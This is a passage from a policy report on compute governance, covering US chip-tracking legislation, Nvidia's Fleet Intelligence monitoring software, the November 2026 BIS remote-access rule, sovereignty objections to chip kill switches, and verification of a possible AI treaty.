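Nvidia and AMD were still seeking changes in September 2026, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it.

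In early December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to attach the act to the final defence package. Her sources said that the text had changed little. She wrote that it would oblige the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet published or voted on the final text. The package has passed every year for half a century, so enactment is likely, but whether an audit on paper is enough will depend on the wording.

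Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. His proposal is much closer to the licensing schemes that Petrie and RAND proposed, and it would meet much more resistance than a location check.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

While the industry association was arguing that tracking might be infeasible, Nvidia was introducing software that does some of it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that data centre operators install on their own machines to report the health, use and location of their GPUs. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to install it, so it was unlikely to stop smugglers.

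Nvidia has since made the software harder to refuse. Nvidia reportedly first required the software for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the program. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department audits them.

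Nvidia said more than 100,000 GPUs were covered. Even if each were equivalent to four H100s, they would make up less than 1 per cent of the 45 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's figures. The requirement should raise the number quickly, and it shows that a dominant manufacturer can use its sales contracts to spread a function in months without redesigning a chip.

This speed comes with a weakness, because the program runs on machines that the owner controls, and it can't disable a GPU or change what it does. A smuggler who buys through a front company has no reason to leave the program running, although a customer that suddenly stops reporting would at least attract attention.

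Some of the data would be useful for recognising training runs as well as for location. Jacobs lists GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth and the performance of the links between machines, which are among the signals that software uses for this. A cooperative cloud company could use the data to show a regulator a fairly detailed picture of its large jobs. The data can't replace signed meters, though, because a company could feed the program false readings.

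### A limit on rented chips

The closest thing to a compute limit now in force relies on paperwork. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access that aims to keep companies from evading export restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the department filed it.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This measure is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100, that is 989 × 16,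 or about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

At the effective rate used throughout this report, 750 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, 10^25 in just over a year and 10^26 in more than ten years. Like a ceiling on ownership, the rule limits how fast a company can compute but doesn't cap its total compute. It would prevent a frontier training run but allow many smaller ones.

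The rule also covers hardware that is already installed, unlike a mechanism built into new chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts to provide this kind of access with chips it already has. Data centres that share workloads over a network count together, which is sensible because low-communication training can spread one training run across several sites. But a company could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers and connect them itself over the internet. Each provider would see a customer below the limit, and the licence requirement depends on what a provider or supplier knows.

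The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that export regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because nothing is shipped to the user. The bureau had also supported a separate bill that would let it regulate such services, which suggests it doubted that it already could. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis.

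US export law gives the government power over chips that leave the country and, less certainly, over foreign data centres. It does not clearly allow the government to put an off-switch in a chip that an American company buys and uses at home. A domestic cap would need its own statute, and Congress has struggled for a year and a half to decide whether exporters must know where their chips are.

### Backdoors and sovereignty

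Nvidia objected to stronger controls in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent weakness for attackers to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose and control. Fleet Intelligence fits that description less well now that some customers must accept it as a condition of doing business.

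Reber's security argument is sound, since a flaw shared by every chip would be especially serious. But it applies much less to a timed reply, which an attacker couldn't use to switch off a chip. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, because foreign buyers may prefer chips that the US government can't disable.

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its complaint may not reflect only security concerns. Still, tracking was only a proposal at the time. If a proposal can put sales at risk, chips with an off-switch under American control would be very hard to sell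 in China.

Other importing countries have milder versions of the same concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research on governments that see such schemes as "AI protectionism", and on countries with so little computing power that they would have almost no say in how the rules worked. Ansari considers the objection to remote disablement mainly political, because few states will accept a foreign government's control over equipment they depend on.

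Trade groups warn that mandatory tracking would discourage exports and give Chinese competitors more of the market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. This would also weaken a compute cap, since every lost sale would replace a chip that carries the mechanism with one that doesn't. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up the growth of the rival's chip industry.

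For now, China's limited chip supply reduces the threat. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, so most buyers who reject an American chip would have to wait a long time for a Chinese one. This gives the United States some leverage to insist on location checks over the next few years. That leverage will shrink as Chinese output grows, and it was never enough to make China itself accept an off-switch.

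### What chipmakers and governments could offer

The obvious way to get buyers to accept the mechanisms is to offer them access to better chips. A government that requires export licences can grant them more easily for chips with safeguards. This is the idea behind the conditional controls in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook. The November rule made such an offer more valuable by extending licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A data centre in Malaysia might well accept location checks, and perhaps an expiring licence, if its chips arrived months earlier.

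The same bargain is hard to offer China. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, aims to block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A government can't offer advanced chips in exchange for accepting a safeguard if its own law forbids selling them. Supporters of the ban would say that no available safeguard is strong enough to justify the sale, and on the evidence about tampering, they are right about current chips.

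Open designs address a different concern, that the mechanism does more than its makers admit. The flexHEG team recommends building the guarantee processor on published security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra so that any government's engineers could look for hidden functions, though Nvidia would still keep the design of the AI chip beside it secret.

Inspection needs less new technology than the other offers. The survey cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no technical obstacle to regular visits to data centres. Inspectors can look at chips of any age from any manufacturer, and if each side inspects the other, neither has to let its rival switch off its chips. But visits take a lot of labour and can't show what happened in the months between them.

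### What a treaty would have to cover

How many chips an agreement can safely miss depends on its cap. A 90-day run needs about 32,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 320 to reach 10^24, the level above which Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training. Out of 45 million H100-equivalents, 320 is about seven per million, and no registration scheme is likely to be that complete. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 4,000 times the 320 needed.

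Waiting for new chips would therefore not be enough, and the main treaty proposals don't depend on it. Scher and colleagues propose that states move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster that small poses little danger. Twenty such clusters connected over the internet could reach it in three months, and inspectors would have to detect them through their staff, purchases or network traffic.

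The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that an agreement could survive the failure of one. Only one relies on security features built into the chip. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, which could cover hardware that already exists, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A state that planned to cheat would have to defeat the devices and keep hundreds of engineers quiet.

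The flexHEG team dropped fully automatic enforcement from early versions of flexHEG, partly because it expected states to see such enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty. Those versions therefore also depend on finding out who owns which chips, which is slow.

Nuclear inspection is the usual model for that work. Ansari cites Baker's conclusion that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become no worse than those arms control has already handled. Smuggled chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they emit no radiation, but chip production is easier to monitor. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips below 14 nanometres, the class that includes advanced AI chips, and such factories are too large and too dependent on specialised equipment to hide easily. States could count new chips as they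 left the factory long before agreeing on what to build into them, and Ansari recommends starting on common standards for chip registers now. Counting new chips would not locate the millions already sold, but it would keep the number of uncounted chips from growing.
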